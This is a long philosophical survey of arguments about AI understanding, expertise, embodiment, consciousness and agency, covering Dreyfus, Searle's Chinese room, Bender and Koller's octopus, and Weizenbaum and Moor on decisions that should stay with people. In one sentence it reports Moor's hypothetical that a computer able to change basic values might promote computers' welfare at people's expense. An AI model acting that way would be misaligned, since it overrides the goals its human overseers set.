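A novice follows strict rules about features that she can pick out without understanding the game, such as how many pieces each side has left. An advanced beginner also notices things that make sense only in context, like a weakness on the king's side. A competent player chooses a goal and looks for whatever on the board bears on it. A proficient player, who has much more experience, sees where the position is heading, and the important parts of it stand out to her. In some positions, for example, almost any master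 will see within seconds that White must attack on the king's side. An expert also sees at once how to attack, without having to work out the right move.

A novice player relies mostly on explicit rules. She begins to rely on them less when she responds to patterns that she could not define, and Dreyfus saw no reason to think that experts use them at all. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum held that the rules are still there but have become unconscious, as they do when people learn to tie their shoelaces. Dreyfus replied that this was like saying that a cyclist who learned with training wheels must now be using invisible ones.

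The comparison shows only that the rules may have disappeared. An expert's impression that a move just came to her is weak evidence about how her brain found it. Critics said the Dreyfus brothers had only described how expertise feels.

Dreyfus concluded that programs built on experts' rules could become competent but never expert. Chess was one of his examples, but in 1997 the computer Deep Blue, which Brey classes as symbolic AI, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Brey defends Dreyfus by arguing that chess is close to a finite problem, so a fast machine can search the promising lines of play, whereas medicine and economics have no comparably well-defined set of options to search. He may be right about medicine, but Deep Blue still showed that a machine can play chess expertly without seeing the board as a grandmaster does.

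Williams had raised the general objection 24 years earlier. Dreyfus wrote of people "zeroing in" on the promising part of a problem. If this means arranging the problem so as to solve it, saying that machines can't zero in gives no reason why they can't solve it. If it means an experience in which the pieces seem to fall into place, machines may well never have it, but Dreyfus had not shown that they need it to solve the problem.

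### The frame problem

*Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) describes the frame problem as how a program that stores a description of the world can determine, when something changes, which of its facts still hold and which may need updating. Suppose a card company's computer stores thousands of facts about a customer, and she moves from Texas to California. Her address and the filling stations where she is likely to use the card have changed, but her date of birth has not. Her employer may have changed, depending on why she moved. A programmer could instruct the program to check only the relevant facts, but the program would still need a way to determine which facts are relevant.

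Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed storing facts in "frames". A frame describes a typical situation, such as a child's birthday party, and lists what normally matters there. Dreyfus replied that a program must recognise a situation as a birthday party before it can use that frame. If it needs a second frame to do this, it needs a third to recognise when the second applies, and so on.

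No list of relevant facts could be complete, either. People who bet on horses usually consider a horse's age, its jockey, its past results and the competition. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A good judge of horses sees that such a fact matters when she comes across it, even though nobody listed it.

Dreyfus thought that people escape the problem because they don't normally rely on a description of the world to get around in it. He drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that people can describe things only because they already know how to deal with them. In Dreyfus's example, people in a classroom ignore the chalk dust in the corners but open the windows when it gets too warm. They don't have to work out that writing "open windows" on the blackboard won't change the windows. Past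 experience has changed how the room looks to them, so they notice what matters without searching for it.

Researchers in the 1960s and early 1970s had avoided the difficulty by confining their programs to "micro-worlds", such as a collection of toy blocks, in which the programmer decided beforehand what could matter. They hoped to make these more realistic and join them together. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that this would never produce common sense, because areas of life such as business and the theatre make sense only to people who already share ordinary human concerns. On their view, a program would need the shared world before it could understand any part of it, and could not get there by adding together separate sets of facts.

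Williams thought this exaggerated. He wrote that some abilities might be separable from the rest, and that only detailed study of simpler animals and partial abilities would show which. He also had an answer to the regress of rules. Dreyfus agreed that the regress stops somewhere in people, because they share practices and simply catch on to some things and not others. Williams saw no reason why such facts could not be explained, and if someone did explain them, an engineer might build a rough version of them into a machine.

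Dreyfus was right to doubt lists of rules, judging by the most ambitious attempt to write one. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat began CYC, a ten-year project to put common sense into more than a million statements, such as that people normally wear underwear. If CYC had matched human common sense, it should have made good machine translation possible, but according to Brey, nobody expected this any longer by 2001. Machine translation became good later, when engineers trained programs on large collections of translated text instead of trying to write the rules themselves.

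### Machines that learn

In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people know how to order it to do. If every computer is limited in this way, Dreyfus's argument threatens all of AI, since people do not know how to turn common sense into orders.

Turing noted that the Analytical Engine was a universal machine, which could imitate any other digital computer if it had enough storage and speed. If any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could too. That is correct, but it assumes that some digital computer can, which Lovelace's followers deny. Turing also said that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out what they would do. A critic might attribute the surprise to a creative act in Turing's own mind,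 but he answered that being surprised by a book or another person requires just as much of a creative act. He thought philosophers mistakenly believe machines cannot surprise us because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it.

His best reply was to propose that engineers write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, so it would be odd to insist that it does only what people know how to order it to do.

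Engineers now build most AI in roughly this way. A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a procedure repeatedly adjusts the strengths until the network's responses fit the examples, and nobody writes down rules for the task. People still write the training procedure, so Lovelace's remark remains true of it. The remark is harder to apply to what a trained system produces, such as OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson reported that an expert on the problem found a construction in the proof that struck her as alien.

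Neural networks also gave Dreyfus an answer to defenders of symbolic AI, who used to ask what could produce intelligent behaviour if not rules. He and his brother had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea he later admitted was vague and unconvincing. He welcomed networks as a much better answer because they store what they learn in the strengths of their connections, not in symbols and rules. He therefore had no objection in principle to intelligence on a digital computer, and he conceded that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. Even if all his arguments about rules succeed, they count only against the symbolic approach.

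He still doubted that networks would succeed, but for a separate reason. Dreyfus and Dreyfus wrote that networks might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". A network has to extend what it has learned to new cases of the same type, but the examples don't determine what counts as the same type. Intelligence tests that ask people to continue a sequence of numbers have the same flaw. Several answers fit, and the test works only because most people share a sense of which one is reasonable. A designer can build a network that generalises only in ways she approves of, but it then relies on her good sense instead of its own, and it will generalise badly in a context she did not foresee.

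Large language models are strong evidence against this prediction. The same model can discuss cookery, contract law and horse racing, though its designers did not decide in advance how it should generalise about any of them. It will usually pick the right meaning of "hot" in a restaurant review, and it can explain why a jockey's quarrel with the owner might affect a race. Brey supposed that a network which generalised as well as a person would need millions of processing units and would have to grow up in an artificial body. Engineers have since built networks of that size, but trained them largely on text.

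### Whether a machine needs a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus accused AI researchers of leaving out the body, following a tradition from Plato to Descartes in which the body only gets in the way of reason. In 1988, Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that a network could learn humanlike associations from its own experience only if it shared people's needs, desires and emotions, and had a humanlike body that could move as people do and be injured.

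The reason for this demand is clearest in Dreyfus's account of neuroscientist Walter Freeman's work on rabbits' sense of smell. When a hungry rabbit finds a carrot by smell, connections strengthen in the part of its brain that handles smell. The next time it meets that smell, activity across the whole region settles into a pattern that reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, in this case food. Learning a new smell slightly shifts all the other patterns. The rabbit never has to look up whether carrots are relevant, because its hunger and past meals have already shaped how it responds.

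Freeman had programmed a model of this on a computer, and Dreyfus accepted that such a model might be a step towards real intelligence. But what matters to a rabbit depends on its needs. Dreyfus argued that human concerns could matter to a machine only if its program included a model of a body very like a human one, along with human pleasures, pains and culture. He thought there was no chance of anyone building such a program.

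Brey finds the claim about bodies unclear. If it means that thinking takes place partly in the body, it is plausible for catching a ball but not for abstract thought, since people who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason. If it means that intelligence can develop only with the help of a body, it is more plausible, because children's first words and numbers concern things they can see and handle. Turing thought that a machine could do without legs or eyes, and cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that teaching needs only some means of communication in both directions. But Keller learned language through touch, so her case is weak evidence that a pupil with no body at all could be taught.

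A body is not enough either. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks of MIT built robots that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting an internal map. Dreyfus thought this was an important advance, but he compared the robots to ants because they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings and did not learn what else might matter. He would presumably say something similar about a humanoid robot with a language model if the robot could not be hurt and had no wants.

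Language models test the weakest step of his argument, the assumption that a machine could respond to what matters to people only if those things mattered to the machine as well. People write constantly about what they want and fear, and a network can learn from that writing which facts they treat as important. A defender of embodiment can answer that the model depends on the experience of the people who wrote the text, who had bodies, and that without them there would have been nothing to learn from. This is true, but it doesn't show that the machine itself needs a body.

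The defender has a stronger case with know-how that is never written down. A nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before any instrument shows it, and be unable to say what she saw. A model trained on her written notes would miss whatever she could not put into words, though one trained on video of the ward might pick some of it up. This limit comes from the data, and engineers can test to what extent adding more would remove it.

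Williams warned against expecting machines to fail where people do. This matters to a hospital that wants to hand decisions about operations to a machine. Its doctors know roughly which cases tend to mislead their colleagues and can ask for a second opinion on those. A system that learned about illness without ever having been ill may make fewer mistakes than the doctors, but it may make them in cases no doctor would think to check.

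## Arguments that machines act without understanding

Searle would deny that the hospital's system understood anything about illness, even if it made no more mistakes than the hospital's doctors and only mistakes that they would also make. He argued against strong AI, the claim that the right program gives a computer a mind, by imagining himself doing the computer's work.

### The Chinese room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers. In time, the rules and his skill at following them become so good that nobody outside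 can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

People also hand him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. He knows what the English words mean, but with the Chinese he only matches shapes. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because he runs the whole program without understanding any Chinese, and a computer running it has nothing that he lacks.

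He later made the argument more general. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics is what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out his version of 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor enough to produce it.
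4. So no program by itself is a mind, or enough to produce one.

Some critics doubt that a running computer is purely formal. Unlike a program printed on paper, which does nothing, it is a physical device whose states cause other states. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied the argument by applying it to a cake recipe. The recipe is only syntax, and syntax is not enough for crumbliness, yet a cook who follows the recipe gets a crumbly cake.

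In the 1990s Searle answered that computation exists only relative to an observer, who could interpret the molecules in a wall as running WordStar, an early word processor. Chalmers and others replied that a computer, unlike a wall, would also have gone through the right steps if someone had typed something different. They are right about the wall, but Searle can make his Chinese room argument without it. According to strong AI, any device running the right program understands, whatever it is made of. A single device that runs the program without understanding would refute this claim, so Searle's argument depends on whether the Chinese room is such a device.

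### Four replies to Searle

According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the room, like the central processor of a computer, and the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that he had memorised the rules and did all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still would not know which Chinese word means "hamburger". He added that if having inputs, outputs and a program were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

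But something inside a person might understand what he does not. The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole compared the memorised system to a second person in the same head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole imagined the people outside asking in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it isn't Searle, so his failure to understand Chinese is not evidence that nobody does.

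*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) agrees with the systems reply that the system in Searle's Chinese room may understand even though the man does not, so the thought experiment fails to refute strong AI. But the argument still poses a challenge, because anyone who believes that the system understands should explain how it can when the part handling the symbols doesn't. The systems reply doesn't explain this. Searle complained that it merely asserts that the system must understand, and he was right that good answers don't prove understanding. The reply therefore gives no reason to believe strong AI.

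Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but argue that it could if it were put in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. He does not know that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, or that some of those he hands back move the legs, and he still does not understand the symbols. He also pointed out that supporters who ask for a camera have already admitted that handling symbols is not enough for understanding.

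Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the theory that thinking is computation, answered that a man passing symbols around inside a robot's head may be the wrong kind of link between a word and a thing, but that this doesn't show every link is wrong. Many philosophers now hold that words get their meaning partly from causal connections with the world. On this view, a robot's symbol could mean "hamburger" if hamburgers caused it in the right way, though nobody has settled what the right way is. Searle never accepted this, because he thought meaning was subjective and tied to consciousness. Whether the robot reply works therefore depends on an unfinished theory of meaning. Even if it does work, Searle was right that a program alone is not enough for understanding, but this would be little obstacle to engineers, who can connect the program to a camera.

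The brain-simulator reply supposes a program that copies every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story. Its supporters argue that if she understands the story, the program must too. Searle responded by imagining a system of water pipes in place of the program. He opens and closes valves according to rules, each connection stands for a synapse (a junction between nerve cells), and the system produces answers in Chinese. He thought it absurd that he and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He argued that they copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

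However, some simulations do produce the real thing. Turing wrote a chess program that a person could follow on paper without knowing the game, and anyone it checkmated would have lost at chess. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like rain or chess, so neither comparison settles the matter. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn devised a case that is harder for Searle to answer, in which chips gradually replace a speaker's brain cells, each doing exactly what the old cell did. She would go on talking as before but, if Searle is right, would at some point stop meaning anything by it. It is difficult to say when this would happen or how she could fail to notice.

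Searle allowed that Martians might think with brains made of something other than nerve cells, and that people might build a thinking machine if they could duplicate the brain's causal powers. But he never specified these powers precisely enough for anyone to check whether a chip has them.

The last of the four is the other-minds reply, that people know others understand Chinese only from how they behave, so they should accept the same evidence from a machine. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a perfectly humanlike robot with a mind if we knew nothing about how it worked, but he thought we would stop once we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. Stopping is reasonable only if a program cannot produce understanding,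 which is what the room was supposed to establish. On Searle's standard, we might also have to look inside an alien that talked with us before believing that it understood us.

In each exchange, Searle relies on a strong impression that there is no understanding in the room or the pipes. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland showed how such an impression could mislead, using the example of a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. He is making such waves, but far too slowly for anyone to see them. A man leafing through rules may likewise be working too slowly for us to recognise understanding. The analogy gives us a reason to distrust Searle's impression, but it does not show that the impression is false.

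### Language models and the octopus

A similar doubt applies to large language models, although they learn from text and Schank's team at Yale wrote its program by hand. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only with other Chinese words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes researchers as "deeply divided" over whether the models understand what they read and write.

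In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a well-known argument that language models don't understand language. They imagine two English speakers who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, but it has never seen the things they describe. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself. It may get by in small talk. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

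*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) classes the octopus as a reformulation of the Chinese room. But unlike the man in the room, who answers every question perfectly, the octopus eventually gives an answer that exposes its lack of understanding. Bender and Koller therefore made a testable prediction.

In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) compares the octopus to early astronomers, who watched lights move across the sky without knowing why. They tried wrong theories, some of which needed circles upon circles to fit the observations, before they found better ones. The octopus could likewise consider every possible theory of what goes on above the water and keep the simplest one that explains the messages. It might begin with messages about tides, which it can observe for itself. If using its own observations counts as cheating, it might begin with conversations about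 physics and mathematics, which contain constants such as π. It can't run experiments on the islands, but Kepler worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already made.

Bender and Koller also predicted that no system could learn arithmetic from text alone. As Guerzhoy notes, by 2023 researchers had taught small language models to add by training them on written sums. Current models also readily give advice about bears, so the bear example is no longer much of a test. A defender of the argument could reply that people have written a great deal about bears and that many models now learn from pictures as well as words, but this would not explain how the small models learned to add.

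Bender and Koller argued that a system exposed only to the form of language has no way to learn meaning, and they expected the octopus's failure on difficult questions to show this. If the octopus answered those questions well, they could still maintain that its words are not about anything, but that claim is like Searle's in that no list of questions can test it.

Other sceptics start from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who looked for the meaning of words in how people use them rather than in something hidden in the mind. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes several of these sceptics. Mallory uses Wittgenstein to explain how models can talk coherently without humanlike understanding. Bottazzi and colleagues argue that the models' fluency bewitches people, who mistake statistical regularity for the steadiness that human conversation needs. This criticism is more promising than one based on inner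 experience because it concerns something observers can see, but it is also more vulnerable to technical progress. If meaning lies in use, these critics would have little to object to in a model that used words as people do, over years and in every kind of interaction.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that Searle and his critics dispute who understands without defining understanding, so Searle can always reply that the machine lacks "real" understanding. It then considers what the rules in the Chinese room must contain. A Chinese speaker can ask for the sum of any two numbers, and no finite book can list all the answers, so the rules must include a general method of adding. That makes them seem closer to a knowledge of arithmetic than to a phrase book. This would not have persuaded Searle, because a definition could prove him wrong only if he had a reason to accept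 it. He wrote that a computer that prints 4 when asked for 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means four.

### Whether a machine could be conscious

Searle later said he had shown that programs are not enough for consciousness, as well as for understanding. His original argument does not directly support the claim about consciousness, since a system might understand a language without feeling anything, or have feelings like a dog's without understanding any language.

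One objection on Turing's list came from a speech by the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who argued that a machine would have to write a sonnet from feeling to count as thinking. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, he said, people adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. He imagined an examiner asking the machine why its sonnet compared someone to a summer's day and not a winter's day. He expected most people to give up the objection if the machine answered sensibly and at length. He admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think.

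However, people's shared biology gives them a better reason than politeness to believe in each other's feelings. Searle made this point about dogs and apes, whose eyes, noses and skin are visibly like ours. Turing's examiner would also learn less from a language model than Turing supposed. The model is trained on what people have written about summer's days and broken hearts, so it could produce convincing answers about feelings whether or not it had any.

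According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026), scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious but agree much less on why. Many have accepted computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness on any hardware. The neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects this in favour of biological naturalism, the view that properties of life may be necessary for consciousness. By these properties he means that organisms continually rebuild themselves, that their brains keep estimating the state of their bodies, and that they have a stake in staying alive. He argues that in an organism these processes may be inseparable from the computations that functionalists care about.

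*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that functionalists claim the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, while biological naturalists claim life is necessary for it, and that both could be wrong. Seth therefore thinks he need not prove that life is necessary, because if the right computations are not enough, that very probably rules out consciousness in digital machines. But showing that computation is not enough is hard. Every creature that people confidently call conscious is alive and has a brain that processes information, so we cannot tell from the known cases which of the two matters.

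Some views lie in between. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, as *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) summarises him, thinks that what matters in principle is what a brain's parts do, but that some of the important details depend on what the parts are made of. He and Seth doubt that ordinary computer chips would be enough. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a related view that digital systems cannot be conscious, but that machines that change continuously instead of in steps might be.

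Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted functionalism as a working assumption in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They used the leading scientific theories of consciousness to draw up fourteen indicators, which are features that would make a system a better candidate for consciousness. For example, according to one theory, information becomes conscious when a "global workspace" with limited capacity broadcasts it to many specialised parts of the brain, so they ask whether a program has such a workspace. They found no strong candidate among the systems of 2023, and no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. The list gives engineers something to look for besides a chatbot's statements about itself, but it can't persuade Seth, because he rejects the functionalist assumption behind it.

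Philosophers are split too. *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2021) reports results from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 academic philosophers completed. Of those who answered the question, about 3 per cent thought that some current AI systems were conscious, and 39 per cent thought that some future ones would be. Expecting conscious machines correlated weakly with thinking that the Chinese room understands. *PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019) had asked visitors to the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the figure for future systems, and their forecast was about 53 per cent. The survey predates ChatGPT by two years, so opinion may have changed since.

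### Whether AI agents act

A woman who opens a window to cool a room acts, because she wants the room cooler and believes that opening the window will cool it. A window that blows open may cool the room too, but it does not act. Many philosophers think that doing something, as opposed to merely causing it, requires reasons, which come from beliefs and desires. A card company's multi-step agent might text a customer and then unblock her card. If the agent has no beliefs or desires, it is hard to see how it could do either for a reason.

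The AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote that even a thermostat can have beliefs. Searle thought this claim was ruinous for strong AI, because a theory of mind should explain how people differ from thermostats, and a theory that attributes beliefs to both fails to do so. He imagined himself inside a robot and said that it "has no intentional states at all", meaning no beliefs, desires or other states that are about something. In his view, the robot moves because of its wiring and its program.

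Daniel Dennett held that calling something a believer is a way of predicting what it will do. On this view, if the company's engineers can best predict the agent by supposing that it wants to stop fraud and believes the customer is in California, then it has that desire and belief in the only sense in which anyone does. This makes agency easy to test for, but it also makes people's own beliefs seem like just a convenient way for observers to predict them, which many philosophers will not accept.

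Others require more than successful prediction. Georges Rey sketched a "modest mind" that perceives, draws inferences, and makes decisions based on its goals and how it represents the world. Fred Dretske thought that a state counts as a belief only if it has the right history, through natural selection or learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his account implies that most machines have only counterfeit beliefs, which may look identical to real ones. But a system that learns might acquire the right history. In that case, a state that came to guide an agent during training because it led to correct decisions might be a belief, while a rule for detecting fraud that a programmer typed in would not be.

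Dennett would count AI agents as agents, Rey and Dretske might, and Searle would not. Engineers can use the word without taking sides because their definition does not mention beliefs or desires. In an example from the encyclopedia, a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, inside it, follows his rules without knowing what is happening outside. Searle is not attacking the city, so if the robot is not an agent either, nobody is attacking it, even though much of it is being destroyed.

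### Who predicts that machines will fail

Searle designed his thought experiment so that the answers in Chinese would be faultless. He said that his desk adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he saw no reason why a machine could not match a native speaker without intentionality too. Even if he is right, a machine with no understanding might choose patients for surgery as well as the best surgeon. Seth's argument doesn't limit what machines can do either, because he separates intelligence, which is a matter of what a system does, from consciousness. Dretske's counterfeit beliefs could guide a machine as reliably as real ones.

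Bender and Koller predicted that text-trained programs would fail on questions that require knowledge of the world, and the evidence since 2020 has mostly gone against them. Harnad, more cautiously, doubted that any machine could pass an unrestricted Turing test without drawing on abilities to sense and move. The text-trained programs that pass for people in five-minute chats don't refute him, because he meant a test with no limit on what the interrogator may ask.

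Dennett, one of Searle's opponents, made the most pessimistic forecast. He believed that programming is what could give something a mind, but he also thought that intelligence requires speed, because a creature that is too slow to work out what is changing around it will not survive. He thought it unlikely that anything but an organic human brain could run the right sort of program. A hospital can test a forecast like Dennett's or Harnad's by trying the machine on its own cases, but Searle's argument makes no prediction for the hospital to test.

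## Arguments that some decisions should stay with people

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should keep certain decisions for themselves however capable machines become. He wrote that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025). He would have advised a hospital not to use a machine to choose patients for surgery, even if tests showed that it chose as well as the best surgeon.

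### Weizenbaum on calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA and knew how little it did, was alarmed that many people who typed to it believed it was intelligent. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) describes his fear that people would hand social and political problems over to computers. Weizenbaum, who was born in Germany, said that the conduct of German academics under Hitler weighed on him, and that he could not sit by while his colleagues at MIT behaved in the same way.

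Weizenbaum distinguished calculation from judgement. Calculation applies logic to whatever it is given and can have only one outcome. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises his view that judgement also takes in non-mathematical factors such as emotions, and needs compassion and wisdom that machines will always lack. A program might work out a prison sentence from the offence and the defendant's record, but a judge can also draw on her own experience of missing someone to consider what ten years away would mean to the defendant's children.

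Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some of these might even be "correct", but he argued that computers would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to Front Porch Republic, he also allowed that a computer might develop a sense of itself, and was willing to consider it a kind of animal. He still thought its intelligence would be alien to human concerns.

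He seems to have had two arguments. The first is that nobody knows how to make computers wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" makes this a temporary ban, which would lapse if somebody built a wise computer. The second is that a machine's grounds for deciding will never be acceptable. Only this argument could support a permanent ban, but he said much less in its favour. Showing that a calculation has only one outcome would not be enough to establish it, since a surgeon's brain may also be able to reach only one conclusion from a given starting point, and nobody would infer that she isn't using her judgement.

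### Moor's reply

The philosopher James Moor answered Weizenbaum in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979). He first addressed the objection that computers do not decide anything. In a narrow sense, deciding just means settling on an option, as when someone picks a card for a magician. In a broad sense, it includes finding out what the options are and weighing them. Moor thought a checkers program by A. L. Samuel decided in the broad sense. It looked a few moves ahead, used a formula to score the positions it might reach, and improved the formula by playing many games, until it beat a champion.

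Moor distinguished the ability to decide from the power to decide, and argued that people confuse the two if they say that only the users of such a program make decisions. Many Americans have the ability to make a president's decisions, but only the president has the power to make them. A hospital that lets a machine choose patients gives it that power, and should first find out whether the machine has the ability.

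Moor held that whether to trust a computer with a decision is a matter for evidence, and that the right evidence depends on the decision. Some decisions have clear standards. We can judge a bettor by how often his horses win, however he explains his picks. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, but we can ask her to justify them. MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections, could justify its advice by showing which of its more than 200 rules had led to it. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

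A computer could therefore be alien to us and still be competent. A visiting doctor may treat the people of a remote tribe better than any of them could, and a computer may know a great deal about infections without ever having one. Moor thought it conceivable that a computer would one day defend its rulings with such good precedents, or such a good theory of justice, that experts would judge it as competent as they were. He claimed only that nobody could rule this out in advance, not that it would happen. Big Questions Online's *Can Machines Become Moral?* supports the same attitude by citing the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in the 1830s that science could never discover what the sun is made of, just as others were developing the method to do it.

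Moor's test for fuzzy decisions has become harder to apply. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that had produced its advice. But a language model can defend a two-year prison sentence as persuasively as a ten-year one, so a court can no longer learn much from a good justification about how the machine reached its answer.

Moor thought that even competent computers should not make every decision, but he found no simple rule for which decisions to leave to people. Forbidding computers to make any decision that people want to make would protect people's freedom to choose which shoe to put on first, but it would also let doctors who enjoy making diagnoses keep making them badly. Another rule might reserve for people whatever they do better, but some work is so dull or dangerous that it would be kinder to accept a slightly worse machine. Letting people always override the computer could be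 dangerous. Moor imagined cars that drove themselves much more safely than people do, but had far more accidents when passengers took over.

He concluded that people must keep the power to choose basic goals and values, such as reducing suffering and searching for truth, and to set priorities among them. People judge everything else a computer does by these values. A computer that could change them might decide to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people.

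Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, doubts that people can keep this choice to themselves, because the decisions that computers make involve values throughout. An example from Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supports Johnson. One possible rule for sharing donated livers ranks patients by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for their distance from the donor's hospital. This seemingly technical penalty involves a value judgement, since a small one favours the sickest patients wherever they live, while a large one favours short journeys, which do less damage to the liver. Moor could answer that people should set the penalty. They can if it is a number in a formula, but they may not be able to find it if a neural network has learned to rank the patients.

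### Acting for the right reasons

Weizenbaum's complaint about the bases of a machine's decisions reappeared in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) explains that the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser noticed that most objections to these weapons depend on flaws that engineers might fix. They wanted an objection that would still apply to a weapon whose decisions were as good as a soldier's.

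*Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) sets out two arguments for leaving some decisions to people. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and machines can only follow rules. This resembles Dreyfus's argument about common sense, and networks that learn from examples weaken both in the same way.

The other objection begins with a soldier in a just war who obeys all the laws of war but kills because he hates the enemy's race. Most people think it would be wrong to send him, and Purves and colleagues suggest this is because he acts for the wrong reasons. They then imagine a sociopath who also obeys the laws but feels nothing about killing. He acts for no moral reason, and it seems wrong to send him too. An autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, so it would be wrong to send the weapon, however well it chose its targets.

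*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers are not ideal ones. A soldier will probably act for the right reasons but may not, while a weapon cannot act for the wrong ones, so the paper considers the weapon morally preferable. This answers the case of the racist well, since a machine that has no reasons does not hate anybody, but it is a weaker answer to the case of the sociopath, whose fault is that he has no moral reasons, because the machine has none either.

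Madock imagines a war in which every soldier stays at home and only robots fight, in a zone without civilians, after both sides have agreed to accept the result. Nobody dies, so he thinks this war must be permissible. But the robots still cannot act for the right reasons, so the argument implies that the war is wrong. Madock concludes that the argument fails to identify what is wrong with war, which is that people suffer and die. Purves and colleagues can reply that they object to machines making decisions about life and death, and no machine makes one in Madock's war. They also allow that a large enough moral advantage, such as far fewer mistakes, could outweigh their objection.

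The soldier examples may not be reliable in any case. It is hard to imagine the racist soldier without suspecting that he will shoot prisoners when his officers are not watching. Purves and colleagues stipulate that he won't, but people may still be uneasy about what he might do rather than about his reasons. Reasons also seem to matter less when the decision is meant to help someone. Few patients would turn down a surgeon who operates mainly for the money, as long as she operates when she should and does it well.

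### Dignity and respect

Other writers say that a machine's decision wrongs the person it concerns. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues that a computer could know only superficially that torture is wrong, because it has never felt pain. Its decisions might be no worse than a person's, but they would be "of a fundamentally different nature". Someone harmed by a computer can't say that it has wronged her, as she could if a moral agent had harmed her.

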